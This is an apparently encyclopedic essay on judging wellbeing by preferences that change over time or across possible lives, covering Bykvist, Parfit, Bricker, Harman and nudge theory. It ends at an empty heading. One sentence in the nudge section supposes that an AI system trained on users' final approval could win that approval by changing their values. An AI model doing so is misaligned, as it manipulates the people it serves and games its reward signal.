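# Judging a person's wellbeing when their preferences change

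## What it means to measure wellbeing by preferences that change

In philosophy and welfare economics, a person's wellbeing is how well their life goes for them. Many theories in both fields measure it by preferences, so that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories run into difficulty because preferences change over the years, sometimes because of the choice being judged.

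Thomas Nagel's much-discussed example in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) is a young person who values risk, spontaneity and strong emotion but expects to value security and tranquillity in twenty years. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) uses the example to ask which period of your life is better for you. In youth you rank your adventurous life above the quiet old age you expect, but in old age you rank the quiet life higher.

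One could reply that there is no single answer, because youth is better relative to your youthful preferences and old age is better relative to your later ones. Bykvist points out that there is then no stable answer to whether your life has got better or worse, which is one of the main things people want a measure of wellbeing for.

### Why theorists use preferences at all

Economists did not always work this way. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), recounts the change. Nineteenth-century writers such as Jevons took utility to be a quantity of happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. Since Pareto, and especially since Hicks in 1939, economists have treated utility as a convenient number that represents a person's ranking of alternatives. The move let them drop a psychology they thought outdated. It also gave them something to observe: happiness is open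 only to introspection, while choices are public. (Harsanyi, an economist himself, adds that choices do not always reveal what people really prefer.)

The philosophical case starts from the fact that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want actual success and love, and would not settle for even a perfect illusion of them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, not to feel good themselves. Pleasure also often depends on a prior desire. For example, a fan enjoys a team's victory because the fan already wanted the team to win.

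This rests on a principle that Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), named preference autonomy, which holds that what is good or bad for someone depends in the end on "his own wants and his own preferences", not on anyone else's idea of the good. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, argues against this view but calls it immensely influential in welfare economics and political theory. The principle protects people from other people's standards, but it helps much less in Nagel's case, where a person's own standard when young conflicts with their own standard when old.

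On a simple preference-based theory, a thing is good for you if you want it, and better for you than another thing if you prefer it to that thing. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows that the two claims must rest on different attitudes. You prefer not having a headache to having one. If that were enough to make the absence of a headache positively good for you, you could improve your life by acquiring anti-headache wishes and satisfying them, which is absurd. Most people are neutral about not having a headache and dislike having one. Bykvist therefore separates *favouring* a thing, which is having a positive attitude to it taken alone, from *preferring* it, which is ranking it above something else. *Disfavouring* a thing is having a negative attitude to it taken alone. Someone can disfavour two jobs and still prefer one to the other. All these attitudes are to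 things for their own sake, so wanting a pay rise only to buy a house does not count.

Changing preferences are also a problem for theories that give preferences a smaller role. Suppose that only objectively worthwhile lives can be good for a person, and that preferences merely break ties between lives of equal worth. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, and the person's preference between them changes, the theorist still has to say which preference breaks the tie.

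### Change over time and change with the life one leads

Nagel's case concerns two periods within one life. Preferences can also depend on which life a person leads, and Bykvist has two cases of this kind. In one, you are deciding whether to marry. You know that if you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that yours falls short, and prefer being single. If you stay single, your standards will be less exacting and you will prefer being married. In the other case, you must choose between a philosophy post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. You will come to prefer whichever you choose.

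Whatever you choose, you will rank the other life higher in the marriage case and be glad of your choice in the career case. Both cases require only that your attitudes differ between the two possible lives, not that your preferences change after the new life has begun. Actual lives usually combine both kinds of variation. Becoming a parent, emigrating or converting to a religion can alter what a person cares about over time, and in ways that would not have happened otherwise. Economists call preferences endogenous when they are shaped by the same choices, consumption or institutions that they are used to judge.

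Bykvist lays such cases out in a table, here called an attitude grid. Each row is a standpoint the person may hold, and each column is a period or life seen from it. Positive numbers stand for favouring, negative numbers for disfavouring and zero for neutrality. He fills in Nagel's case like this:

| | Life in youth | Life in old age |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes in youth** | 4 | 1 |
| **Attitudes in old age** | 1 | 2 |

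Each row shows the person's preference at one time. In youth the person favours both periods but favours youth more, 4 against 1. In old age the person favours old age more, 2 against 1. Each column shows the person's views of one period at different times. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the person's attitude to each period during that period. Diagonalism, Bykvist's own view, compares only the numbers on this diagonal, here 4 and 2.

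The exact figures are arbitrary, since only the order within each row matters for expressing the two preferences. Comparing the 4 with the 2 requires a further assumption, that the strength of attitudes at twenty-five and at seventy can be compared. Bykvist also stipulates that the two periods last equally long and that the attitudes in each row are equally informed, rational and autonomous. This rightly makes the problem harder, because nobody can then dismiss the old person as confused or the young one as ignorant.

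When preferences vary across possible lives, the rows and columns represent lives instead of times. In the career case, the larger number in each row is on the diagonal, since you prefer the life you are leading. In the marriage case, it is off the diagonal.

### Which conflicts are real

Many changes of preference do not belong in the grid as conflicts. Harsanyi imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for one drug because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If he learns that another drug is best and asks for that instead, his ranking of the drugs has reversed. But he wanted to get well all along, and only his information about how to do so has changed.

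In other cases, a person's present and informed preferences seem to disagree only because what the person wants is described too briefly. Harsanyi discusses the philosopher James Griffin's example of someone who doesn't like caviar now but would like it very much after training their palate. Harsanyi answers that this person likes caviar eaten with a trained palate but not caviar eaten with an untrained one, two attitudes that are consistent with each other.

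Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, treats desires for the future in a similar way. A diner orders a huge meal and wants dessert after it, not realising that the desire will be gone by then. Bricker compares whole possible worlds, including the desires the person will have in them, so the choice is between getting dessert without wanting it and going without dessert, also without wanting it. If the diner wants dessert only on condition of still wanting it when it comes, the diner prefers the second option even while ordering. Such a desire is usually called conditional on its own persistence. If it is going to lapse, it gives no reason to bring the dessert, so the diner's earlier and later selves agree.

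Many everyday desires are probably like this, because their whole point is the enjoyment of satisfying them. Ideals are different. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and he wants this even for a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Someone who believes marriage is sacred may favour being married even in a life where they no longer care for it.

So a rough test is to ask the person whether they want the thing even for a time, or a life, in which they do not want it. If they say no, the conflict was only apparent. Nagel's case could go either way. The young person may rank the quiet years low only because they expect to be bored, and would be happy enough with an armchair if they came to like armchairs. Learning that they will like them then removes most of the disagreement. But if the young person thinks a cautious life is a wasted one, and that contentment with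 it would make things worse, the disagreement stands. The test will not always give a clear answer, since people may never have asked themselves the question and a single desire can be partly taste and partly ideal.

### Why better-informed preferences can change too

One natural response is that the problem would disappear if theorists counted only rational preferences, rather than preferences as they happen to be. Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which they show in behaviour, mistakes included, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Some such distinction is needed because, without it, getting the useless drug would count as good for the man with pneumonia who wants it.

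The distinction corrects errors, but preferences can change without any error. As Bykvist argues, what people would want with full information still depends on their psychological make-up, and that make-up is what changes. Nagel's young person may know every fact about old age, including how peaceful it will feel, and still find it a dull prospect, while the old person, knowing just as much, may still find the adventures tiresome.

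A defender can require that the bachelor in the marriage case also know that he would not favour married life if he were living it. If he wants to marry only on condition that he will go on wanting it, he might then stop favouring marriage now, because he would see no point in a marriage he won't want. But if his desire expresses an ideal, he can know exactly how he would feel as a husband and still favour marriage, regarding that feeling as a failing in his married self. The extra information therefore resolves only the cases that Bricker's analysis had already resolved.

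One could guarantee that every possible self has the same ideal preferences by defining them as the preferences of somebody who knows what is objectively valuable and cares about nothing else. But the objective values would then settle which life is better, and the preferences would add nothing. They could not even break ties, because such an idealised person would be indifferent between two equally valuable lives.

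The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this difficulty for preference-based theories in 1979, and Harsanyi replied by restating his own theory in terms of satisfaction with one's life as a whole. On this version, a person's utility is the degree to which their experiences and circumstances, now and as they can reasonably be expected to develop, satisfy the informed preferences they have *at present*. Past and future preferences do not count, so they cannot conflict with present ones. This gives a definite answer on any given day, which may be enough for a survey of how people are faring today. But it does not determine which stage of a life was better. The twenty-five-year-old and the seventy-year-old each rank the other's stage second by their present preferences, so the verdict is still relative to the stage at which the person judges.

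### Periods, whole lives and choices

Nagel's case, as Bykvist poses it, is about *temporal wellbeing*, which is how well off a person is during one period. *Lifetime wellbeing* is how good the whole life is for them, and it may not be a simple total of the periods. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman observes that people tend to prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, and that this preference is about the trend rather than the total. People also have preferences about the order of events. Bykvist, for example, wants to work hard before he receives gratitude for it, and no single moment can satisfy that preference. So someone could determine which of the two periods was better and still not know how good the life was.

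Bricker asks about whole lives from the start. In one of his examples, a man achieves every goal he set himself in youth, but as he enters old age he looks back with disgust and considers it all a waste. His life went well by his early preferences and badly by his later ones, and Bricker accepts neither judgment as the overall verdict. He also distinguishes this kind of assessment from advice. He defines the prudent act as the one that actually turns out best for the person, even if they couldn't have known it would. Only someone with extraordinary knowledge of their own past, future and possible lives could use the theory to decide what to do.

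A standard of wellbeing that depends on what you choose creates a separate problem when you are choosing. Suppose the preferences you end up with determine which career is better for you, so that the philosopher's life is better if you go to Oxford and the fiddler's is better if you go to Sweden. You must then know which you will choose before you can find out which is better. But Bykvist argues that once you believe you will choose Oxford, there is no point in deliberating about whether to choose it.

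One repair is to count an option as right if it would still look at least as good as the alternatives once you had taken it. In the career case both options meet this condition, so you may choose either. In the marriage case neither does, because whichever you chose, the other would look better. Bykvist takes this as a serious objection to the repair, because you have to do one or the other, and at least one should be right.

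## The view that earlier and present preferences decide

What someone facing the career or marriage choice wants today, before choosing, is the same whichever option they take. Judging both options by today's preferences therefore gives a definite answer, even if each option would change the person. It also fits the common view that a choice belongs to the person making it, who should decide by their own preferences rather than those of someone they may become.

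### The case for present preferences

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned this thought into the present-aim theory of what people have most reason to do. On its instrumental version, you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil your present desires, with stronger desires counting for more. The deliberative version instead uses the desires you would have now if you were informed and thinking clearly, which are much like Harsanyi's true preferences. Parfit prefers a critical version, which adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason to act. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

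The main rival is the self-interest theory, on which you should do what is best for your life as a whole and give equal weight to all its parts. Parfit argues against it by drawing a parallel between "I" and "now". Suppose someone asks a self-interested person why they won't give up their own happiness for the greater happiness of others. The self-interested person can answer that they are asking what *they* have reason to do, and that a reason can be theirs without being everyone's. But they are also asking what they have reason to do *now*. If a reason can hold for one person and not another, it seems that it can also hold for a person at one time and not at another. The self-interested person has to resist this conclusion while still relying on the claim that reasons can differ between people.

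The parallel is only formal, as Parfit admits, since moments in a life do not resemble people. Anyone who finds it convincing could instead become neutral between people as well as between times. His argument about ideals is more persuasive.

Suppose Nagel's adventurous young man thinks his values are justified, not mere tastes. If he had to give his predicted middle-aged values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing a petition now because it could embarrass his more conservative later self. He could discount those later values because he might never hold them, but not because he now finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give values you believe are worthless the same weight as values you believe are justified. He compares values with beliefs. You can say that something is true although you will one day stop believing it, but you cannot honestly say that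 it is true although you do not believe it now.

The young man might object that he expects to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if the young man can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. That seems right, but it leaves out people who expect experience to improve their judgment and can't tell how their views will change. They have a reason to keep their options open, though they can already recognise that reason.

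Parfit's argument covers values and ideals. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, defends the same policy for ordinary wants. He imagines wanting to spend all his money on movies now, while knowing that at fifty he will wish he had saved it for a house. He argues that if he had to choose by both preferences, he would be choosing as if he ranked each above the other, and nobody can maximise on a ranking like that. But nobody has to adopt both rankings whole. Bricker, for example, gives preferences held at different times numerical strengths and combines them into a single ranking. MacIntosh also asks a question that is much harder to answer, which is why it should matter to him now that he will later get something he does not now care about.

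Nagel thought that this kind of theory makes imprudence rational and treats a person's future self as less real than the present one. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, answers that future preferences still count in several ways, but always through present ones. You may simply want your later self to get what he wants. Or you may plan to write this evening, and buy food now although you aren't hungry, because you will need to eat before you write. A future preference can also be an obstacle to a present one. Someone who most wants a demanding career, but foresees a desire for children that would probably ruin it, may do better to train for a less demanding one. Most people care how their later years go, so the theory probably gives them reason to be fairly prudent. It gives no such reason to a person who is indifferent to their own old age, unless it adds,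 as Parfit's critical version could, that this indifference is irrational.

These arguments concern what it is rational to do. It does not follow that a life goes better for a person if it satisfies the preferences they had when they chose it, and Parfit denies that it does. He writes that, on any plausible theory of self-interest, deciding what would be best for someone means giving equal weight to every part of their life and no extra weight to their present desires. We may think it wrong to override those desires for the person's own good, but only because doing so would infringe their autonomy. So the best case for present preferences is about who should decide, and one can accept it while still thinking that people sometimes rationally decide against their own good.

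### Whether abandoned preferences keep any weight

MacIntosh thinks a value can justify an action only while the person holds it, so abandoned preferences count for nothing. Many theorists of wellbeing can't dismiss them so easily, because they think a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the desires the person has throughout it, including past desires. Parfit noticed that such theorists rarely discussed past desires, apart from the last wishes of the dead. Bykvist's *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (2003) is one of the few papers on the subject.

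In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a past preference can still be satisfied. A desire is fulfilled when the desired event occurs, so a wish you had last year about today can come true today, whether or not you still have it.

Bricker's example of a dying author makes the best case for giving such wishes weight. The author's one passion throughout his life has been to write a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. He finishes the book and immediately falls fatally ill. As his last act, he can send the manuscript to a publisher, which will ensure his fame, or leave it where nobody will ever find it. He then decides, neither on a whim nor in a frenzy, that he does not care about posthumous fame, and he now prefers not to publish.

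Bricker thinks that if somebody had asked the author in his youth whether to leave the decision about publishing to his altered later self, he would have answered "definitely not!" His earlier desire was therefore not conditional on its own persistence, and Bricker holds that a prudent man would take it into account. The strength of a desire also matters, so the earlier one doesn't win merely because he had it for longer. Bricker averages the values a person assigns over a whole life and calls the result timeless utility. He also describes a different conception of prudence, on which only present and future preferences count, which implies that the author should clearly not publish.

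Parfit describes a similar case, in which a man works for fifty years to save Venice and makes regular payments to a preservation fund. Throughout those years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If past desires count as much as present and future ones, and desires count for more the longer he holds them, the two old ones may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he no longer wants to continue and never will again.

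One can also defend the past self by appealing to reciprocity. Anyone who starts a twenty-year project relies on their future self to finish it. If they think their future self ought to cooperate, it is hard to see why they owe nothing to the earlier self whose projects they have inherited. This argument has some force for a person who still makes long-term plans, but less for the dying author, who will never again need a later self's help. It also does not settle how much an inherited project should count against a new one.

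The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the best-known example on the other side. A six-year-old wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone would think we should consider this wish when planning what is best for him at fifty, let alone that he should take the ride if he hates roller coasters by then.

Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a less fanciful example. Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister used to be strongly against selling, but now has a weaker preference for it. If only strength counts, Tom should keep the house, and his sister will be frustrated today for the sake of something she no longer wants. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counter-intuitive, and most readers will probably agree. However, Tom may defer to her present wishes because it is for her to say what she wants, which is the earlier point about autonomy.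 The example therefore does not show that her old preference has no bearing on how well her life goes.

Past preferences are surprisingly hard to exclude on principle. If satisfying a preference were valuable only through the pleasure the person takes in it, past preferences would not count, since satisfying them gives no such pleasure. But this view would exclude many other preferences too. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows that they are, and on this view satisfying that wish would have no value unless it brought him pleasure. He suspects that R. M. Hare overlooked this consequence when he dismissed past preferences in 1989. Giving past preferences reduced weight would avoid both excluding them and counting them fully, and Brandt himself, despite his roller coaster example, was unwilling to "ignore past desires altogether". But Rønnow-Rasmussen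 can find no explanation in Brandt of how much they should count, or why.

### Ideals, passing wants and work already done

The distinction between passing wants and ideals accounts for part of this disagreement. The six-year-old presumably wanted the ride because he expected to enjoy it. If he could have understood that he would hate it at fifty, he might well have withdrawn the request. He probably wanted the ride only on the condition that he would still want it when the time came. If so, his wish lapsed when he stopped wanting the ride, and there is nothing left to weigh. The author's ambition, by contrast, was meant to hold even if he lost interest in it.

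But an ideal can also lose its authority when you change your mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit observes that you can plausibly ignore a desire you gave up for this reason, since it depended on a judgment you now reject. The author may be in this position, if he has come to think that fame is worthless. The exception is a person who sees their own change of mind as a corruption, and so still partly believes what they used to believe. In a footnote, MacIntosh leaves open a similar exception, that perhaps one should go on acting on an old value if it was not rational to give it up.

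Parfit's would-be poet is a harder case, because neither explanation applies to him. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He has since lost the desire, without deciding that poetry is any less worthwhile. If past desires count equally with present ones, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he has no wish to. Parfit expects most people to find this hard to believe.

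He uses the case to challenge the self-interest theory. If the poet may ignore his old desire just because it is past, then it matters when a person has a desire, and we need some other reason why he must give full weight to desires he will have later. The natural reply is that he will be there to feel the frustration of a later desire, but nobody is left to feel the frustration of a past one. This reply makes the experience of satisfaction what counts, so it has the same trouble with Rønnow-Rasmussen's daughters.

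The work each person has done towards their aim may explain more about these cases than the strength or kind of their desire. The author and the man who tried to save Venice have each given most of a lifetime to their aim, while the child has done nothing towards his, and Parfit tells us only what the would-be poet wanted. Suppose Venice is destroyed after the death of someone who worked for fifty years to save it. Parfit finds it defensible, though not compelling, to say that this person's life went less well than we had believed, because their life's work was in vain. Perhaps the success of the author's work still matters in the same way, rather than his old desire as such. His life might then go better if a friend found the manuscript and published it, even if he has no reason left to post it himself.

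### When the preferences depend on the choice

So far the person has had definite past and present preferences to consult. Bykvist considers a different rule that judges every possible life by the preferences the person has in the life they actually lead. For simplicity, he assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout any one life. The Oxford philosopher and the Swedish fiddler therefore share no earlier preferences, and the verdict depends on which of them the person becomes.

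One result is close to a contradiction. A life can be better for you even though you would not be better off leading it. In the marriage case, if you stay single, you prefer married life, so by your actual preferences it is the better life for you. But if you had married, you would have preferred being single, and marriage would not have been better for you. Bykvist thinks this result cannot be right.

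The rule is also useless to someone who is still choosing, as the previous section explained. Bricker makes the same objection and adds a case in which the rule gives a definite but terrible answer. A man can take a pill that will make him the willing slave of a wicked master, with a life that is miserable even by the preferences he will then have. The pill will also make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened instead. If he refuses it, his life will be good by his own standards. If he takes it, he will have chosen the best life open to him, judged by his actual preferences, because he will rank every alternative even lower.

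One repair is to have "actual" always refer to our own world, so that the preferences people have here also determine how good their other possible lives would have been. If you in fact became a philosopher and are glad of it, then the philosopher's life is better for you than the fiddler's, and this remains true when we imagine you in Sweden.

Bykvist raises two problems for judging every possible life by the person's preferences in our world. First, we sometimes compare the lives that a child would have had if its parents had conceived it, but such a child has no preferences in our world. The parents may have preferences about its life, but a person's wellbeing must in the end depend on their own preferences. The second problem affects everyone, because the standard doesn't adapt to the person you would have been. If you are in fact a philosopher, your preferences as a philosopher determine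 how good your life as a fiddler would have been, however different you would have been. Yet people turned to preferences partly because they wanted a standard that adapts to the person whose life it is. The view also doesn't obviously help someone choosing between lives, because before you decide, you don't know whether our world is the one where you go to Oxford or the one where you go to Sweden.

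Real people do have preferences before they choose a job, and these are the same whichever job they then take. Using these preferences, as the present-aim theory does, removes the circularity. But a measure of wellbeing based on them would be just as insensitive to how the person changes, since it would evaluate thirty years of playing the fiddle in Sweden by the tastes of someone who had not yet moved there.

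## The view that later preferences decide

A fiddler who has spent thirty years in Sweden knows what that life is like, which they did not know when they chose it. The later self also has to live with the result of the choice. This suggests letting later preferences decide. On this view, one option is better for you than another if you will prefer having taken it once you have lived with the result. A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, imagines a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when its holder turns eighty. Going by their present values, someone who loves Disney World now would pay a high price for the pass, although they can expect to care little for Disney World at eighty.

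Paying that price seems foolish, but the example may not involve a real disagreement between the two selves. Someone who likes theme parks probably wants to visit them only while they still like them, so even the present self has little reason to buy the pass. Where the two selves really disagree, the argument for the view has to rest mostly on the later self's greater knowledge.

### Being glad afterwards

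People often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes wondering one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. Harman shows that this reasoning, which looks good here, also supports choices that seem wrong.

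In one of Harman's cases, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and learn to speak. They know deaf adults whose characters and friendships owe much to their deafness, and who do not wish they had been cured. If the parents refuse the implant, Stevie will probably grow up happy. They will love him as the person he has become and be glad they refused, so by the same reasoning that led Harman to go back to her paper, they should refuse.

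In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) had already described another of these cases. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks waiting would have been better, and that she probably made things worse for herself too. But he argues that if she loves her actual child, we can't call her irrational for not regretting her choice, all things considered.

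Harman sets aside some easy failures. A drug might make you happy with terrible choices while you were making them, or an expedition might convince you, on misleading evidence, that you had made a great discovery. Your later gladness would then be unreasonable or mistaken, and you could ignore it. The parents and the young mother are making no such mistake. Harman reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

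1. Later I will be glad of this choice, reasonably and without having been misled.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and that I will be no worse placed to know the facts or judge their value, I should prefer it already.
3. So I should prefer this choice now.
4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the second step, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It is appealing because it resembles a principle about beliefs. If you know what you will believe once you have more evidence, it makes sense to believe it now, because your later self is in effect an expert on the same question. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change with the believer. Preferences have no such fixed aim, Harman argues, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. Once the young mother has a child to love, it is reasonable for her to prefer that he exist.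 Before she conceives, there is no such child, so she can't use the later preference to justify conceiving him. Likewise, Stevie's parents do not yet love the particular adult he would become without the implant.

Harman also draws a stronger conclusion from Stevie's case. She thinks his parents' gladness is perfectly reasonable even though the outcome is worse in every way they should care about. Stevie would have existed either way, whereas the girl's child exists only because of her decision. Harman also assumes that Stevie's life would have gone better with hearing. Many deaf advocates reject that assumption, but her objection to Reflection for Desires needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf.

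A preference theorist may suspect that Harman has begged the question, because she judges outcomes by a standard that does not depend on anyone's later preferences. Harman acknowledges the disagreement in a footnote. On a desire-satisfaction theory, the later satisfaction helps to make the act right, while she treats it only as evidence. But the young mother can be glad of her child and still think that her own life would have gone better if she had waited. Her gladness is a preference about the whole outcome, including her child's existence, so even a preference theorist should not infer her wellbeing from it.

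The objection is less convincing when love for another person plays no part. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. It would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these traits, although she now doesn't mind her laziness and likes challenging authority. She thinks that here too her later gladness is a bad argument for enlisting, but admits that the mistake is harder to see. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised the worry that she had refuted the principle only for preferences based on love. She replied that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a restricted version. Her reply seems too quick, because a restricted version could have its own support when the later self has learnt something.

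### Experiences nobody can assess in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that we can learn some things only by experiencing them. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, distinguish two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if you must have it to find out what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes a core belief, value or practice. Becoming a parent, for example, can transform someone in both ways.

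In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul and Healy (2013) observe that people once had children for reasons such as producing an heir or insuring against destitution, and that the decision now has a more personal significance. Prospective parents are supposed to think carefully about whether they want this life. Paul argues that they can't know what it would be like for them, and so can't rationally choose on that basis. If she is right, anyone who defers to their later preferences can't predict what those preferences will favor.

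The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees. He argues that people resemble one another, so you can learn a lot from older people like yourself who have already faced the choice, and from research that compares people's predicted happiness with their actual happiness. Gelman (2025), in *My Thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"*, also points out that parents deciding whether to have another child already have direct experience of parenthood.

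Gelman is probably right that people can make a useful forecast in this way, but its usefulness depends on what they forecast. Sebo and Paul note that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. If nearly all parents do, we learn little about whether parenthood improved their lives by asking whether they are glad. We would learn more by asking how happy they are, but then later preferences would no longer decide. Asking which set of preferences the person would rather have may not settle the conflict either, because, as Sebo and Paul add, the earlier and later selves may disagree about that too.

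### Nudges that produce their own approval

Governments run into the same problem when they try to influence choices. A nudge steers people towards one option without removing the others, as when a university enrols its staff in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, said the aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks a route to the driver's chosen destination. Under the test that Pettigrew (2023) spells out in *Nudging for Changing Selves*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would endorse it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and freedom from bias.

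Many nudges are easy to justify because they serve aims that people already had. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, and who is very glad of his doctor's text reminders. Mary is a harder case because she prefers whichever health plan is the default, whether it is a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive one with fuller cover. Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about an operation, will follow his doctor's advice whether it is for or against.

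Since Mary and Thomas will approve of either nudge, Sunstein accepts that the test can't show which is better. He suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out nudges whose results people dislike.

In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switched between two readings of the test. One covers people who know they have a self-control problem, and the other relies on "latent" preferences that people's errors supposedly hide. He also argues that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either reading. Mary's case partly supports him, since she has no self-control problem and apparently no latent preference between the plans.

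Sometimes a nudge reverses a preference that the person already had. As Pettigrew recounts, Paul and Sunstein objected in 2019 that a nudge can change people's values and so produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Pettigrew imagines being happily child-free when the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet officials pushed him towards a goal he did not have, knowing that he would come to have it. Sunstein had already cited the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero loves Big Brother. An AI system trained on its users' final approval could likewise gain that approval by changing their values.

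In a later paper, *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein describe the test as indeterminate for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. They suggest that direct measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

One repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. That rules out the adoption nudge, but another of Pettigrew's cases meets this requirement. Suppose you value life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120, and will keep these values if you stay child-free. If you adopt, you will come to value life as a parent at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. You now want to adopt, you will be glad if you do, and you will slightly regret it if you don't. Yet it seems better to have a slight regret in a life you value at 120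 than to live one you value at 12. Pettigrew's own test therefore uses a weighted average of the values that a person's different selves hold.

The same case is evidence against a more cautious version of the hindsight view, which says you should always do something if you will reasonably prefer having done it whichever choice you make. Harman leaves open whether this is true. Pettigrew's would-be parent meets the condition and still seems to have good reason not to adopt, provided that a value of 120 in one life really is greater than a value of 12 in another.

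### The career and marriage cases

In the career case, your later preferences will approve of whichever job you take. Harman shows that this approval is not enough to make both choices reasonable. Whether the fourteen-year-old conceives now or waits until her twenties, she will love her child and be glad of her choice. It is still unreasonable for her to conceive now, because her life will go much better if she waits.

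Picking the option that would leave you *more* glad doesn't help. Harman describes a woman with four children who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will feel only the milder satisfaction of having been sensible. So if strength of feeling decided the matter, she should have the child.

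In the marriage case you will regret either choice, so later regret can't be a sufficient reason to reject an option.

Both cases also expose a gap in the argument from knowledge, since the later self has lived only one of the two lives. The fiddler knows what it is like to play for a living in Sweden but can only imagine the philosophy post in Oxford, so his preference between them rests partly on a guess. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, concludes from the marriage case that a prudent choice should ignore the attitude you would have to a life if you were not living it. On that view, the choice should take into account the husband's opinion of being married but not his envy of the single life he never had.

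### When later approval is evidence

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad you did something is usually a good reason to think you should do it. When she works on her paper, for example, things go better, and this is both why she is glad and why she was right to work. Expecting to be glad stops being a good reason if you know that the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, would come from attachment to a particular person, or would come from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been. This last exception is broad, and could cover most choices that change someone deeply.

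Later approval is evidence that a choice benefited someone only to the extent that a bad choice would have made approval less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 in 100 people are glad after a choice that benefited them and 90 in 100 are glad after one that didn't. If you start with even odds that a person benefited, learning that they are glad raises the chance from 50% to about 51%, while learning that they regret the choice lowers it to about 33%. So when almost everybody ends up glad, as parents may, regret is much stronger evidence than approval.

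Approval is stronger evidence of a benefit when the person has also learnt something that would have mattered to them before. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings convinced him that it was too dangerous. He presumably never wanted to crash, so he is applying an old concern to better information. Mary learns nothing about health insurance from the default, so her approval of the plan is weak evidence that it suits her.

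Larger changes usually mix the two. *Yes, We Can! But Should We?* (2026) discusses "neuroscaping", deliberate intervention to reshape a person's experience, which could also change how the person evaluates that experience. The paper argues that contentment afterwards is then part of the outcome to be judged, "not an independent audit of it". Finding out what one intervention does can't by itself show what the next one should aim at.

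The same is true of ordinary parenthood. Pettigrew's reluctant parent valued his friends, his volunteering and his spare money. After adopting, he may discover that he kept most of his friends and that looking after the child absorbs him more than he had imagined. He could not have known this beforehand, and it would have mattered to him if he had. If he says only that he can't imagine life without this child, he is probably telling the truth, but he would very likely say the same if he had lost all his friends.

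## The view that each possible life is judged by the preferences held in it

Whether you marry or stay single, you will find out what you think of the life you chose. Bykvist advised ignoring the attitude you would have to a life you were not living. That leaves one judgment on each life, made by the self who leads it. You can then ask which self would value their own life more. Bricker built a theory of prudence on this comparison.

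### Bricker's average over a lifetime

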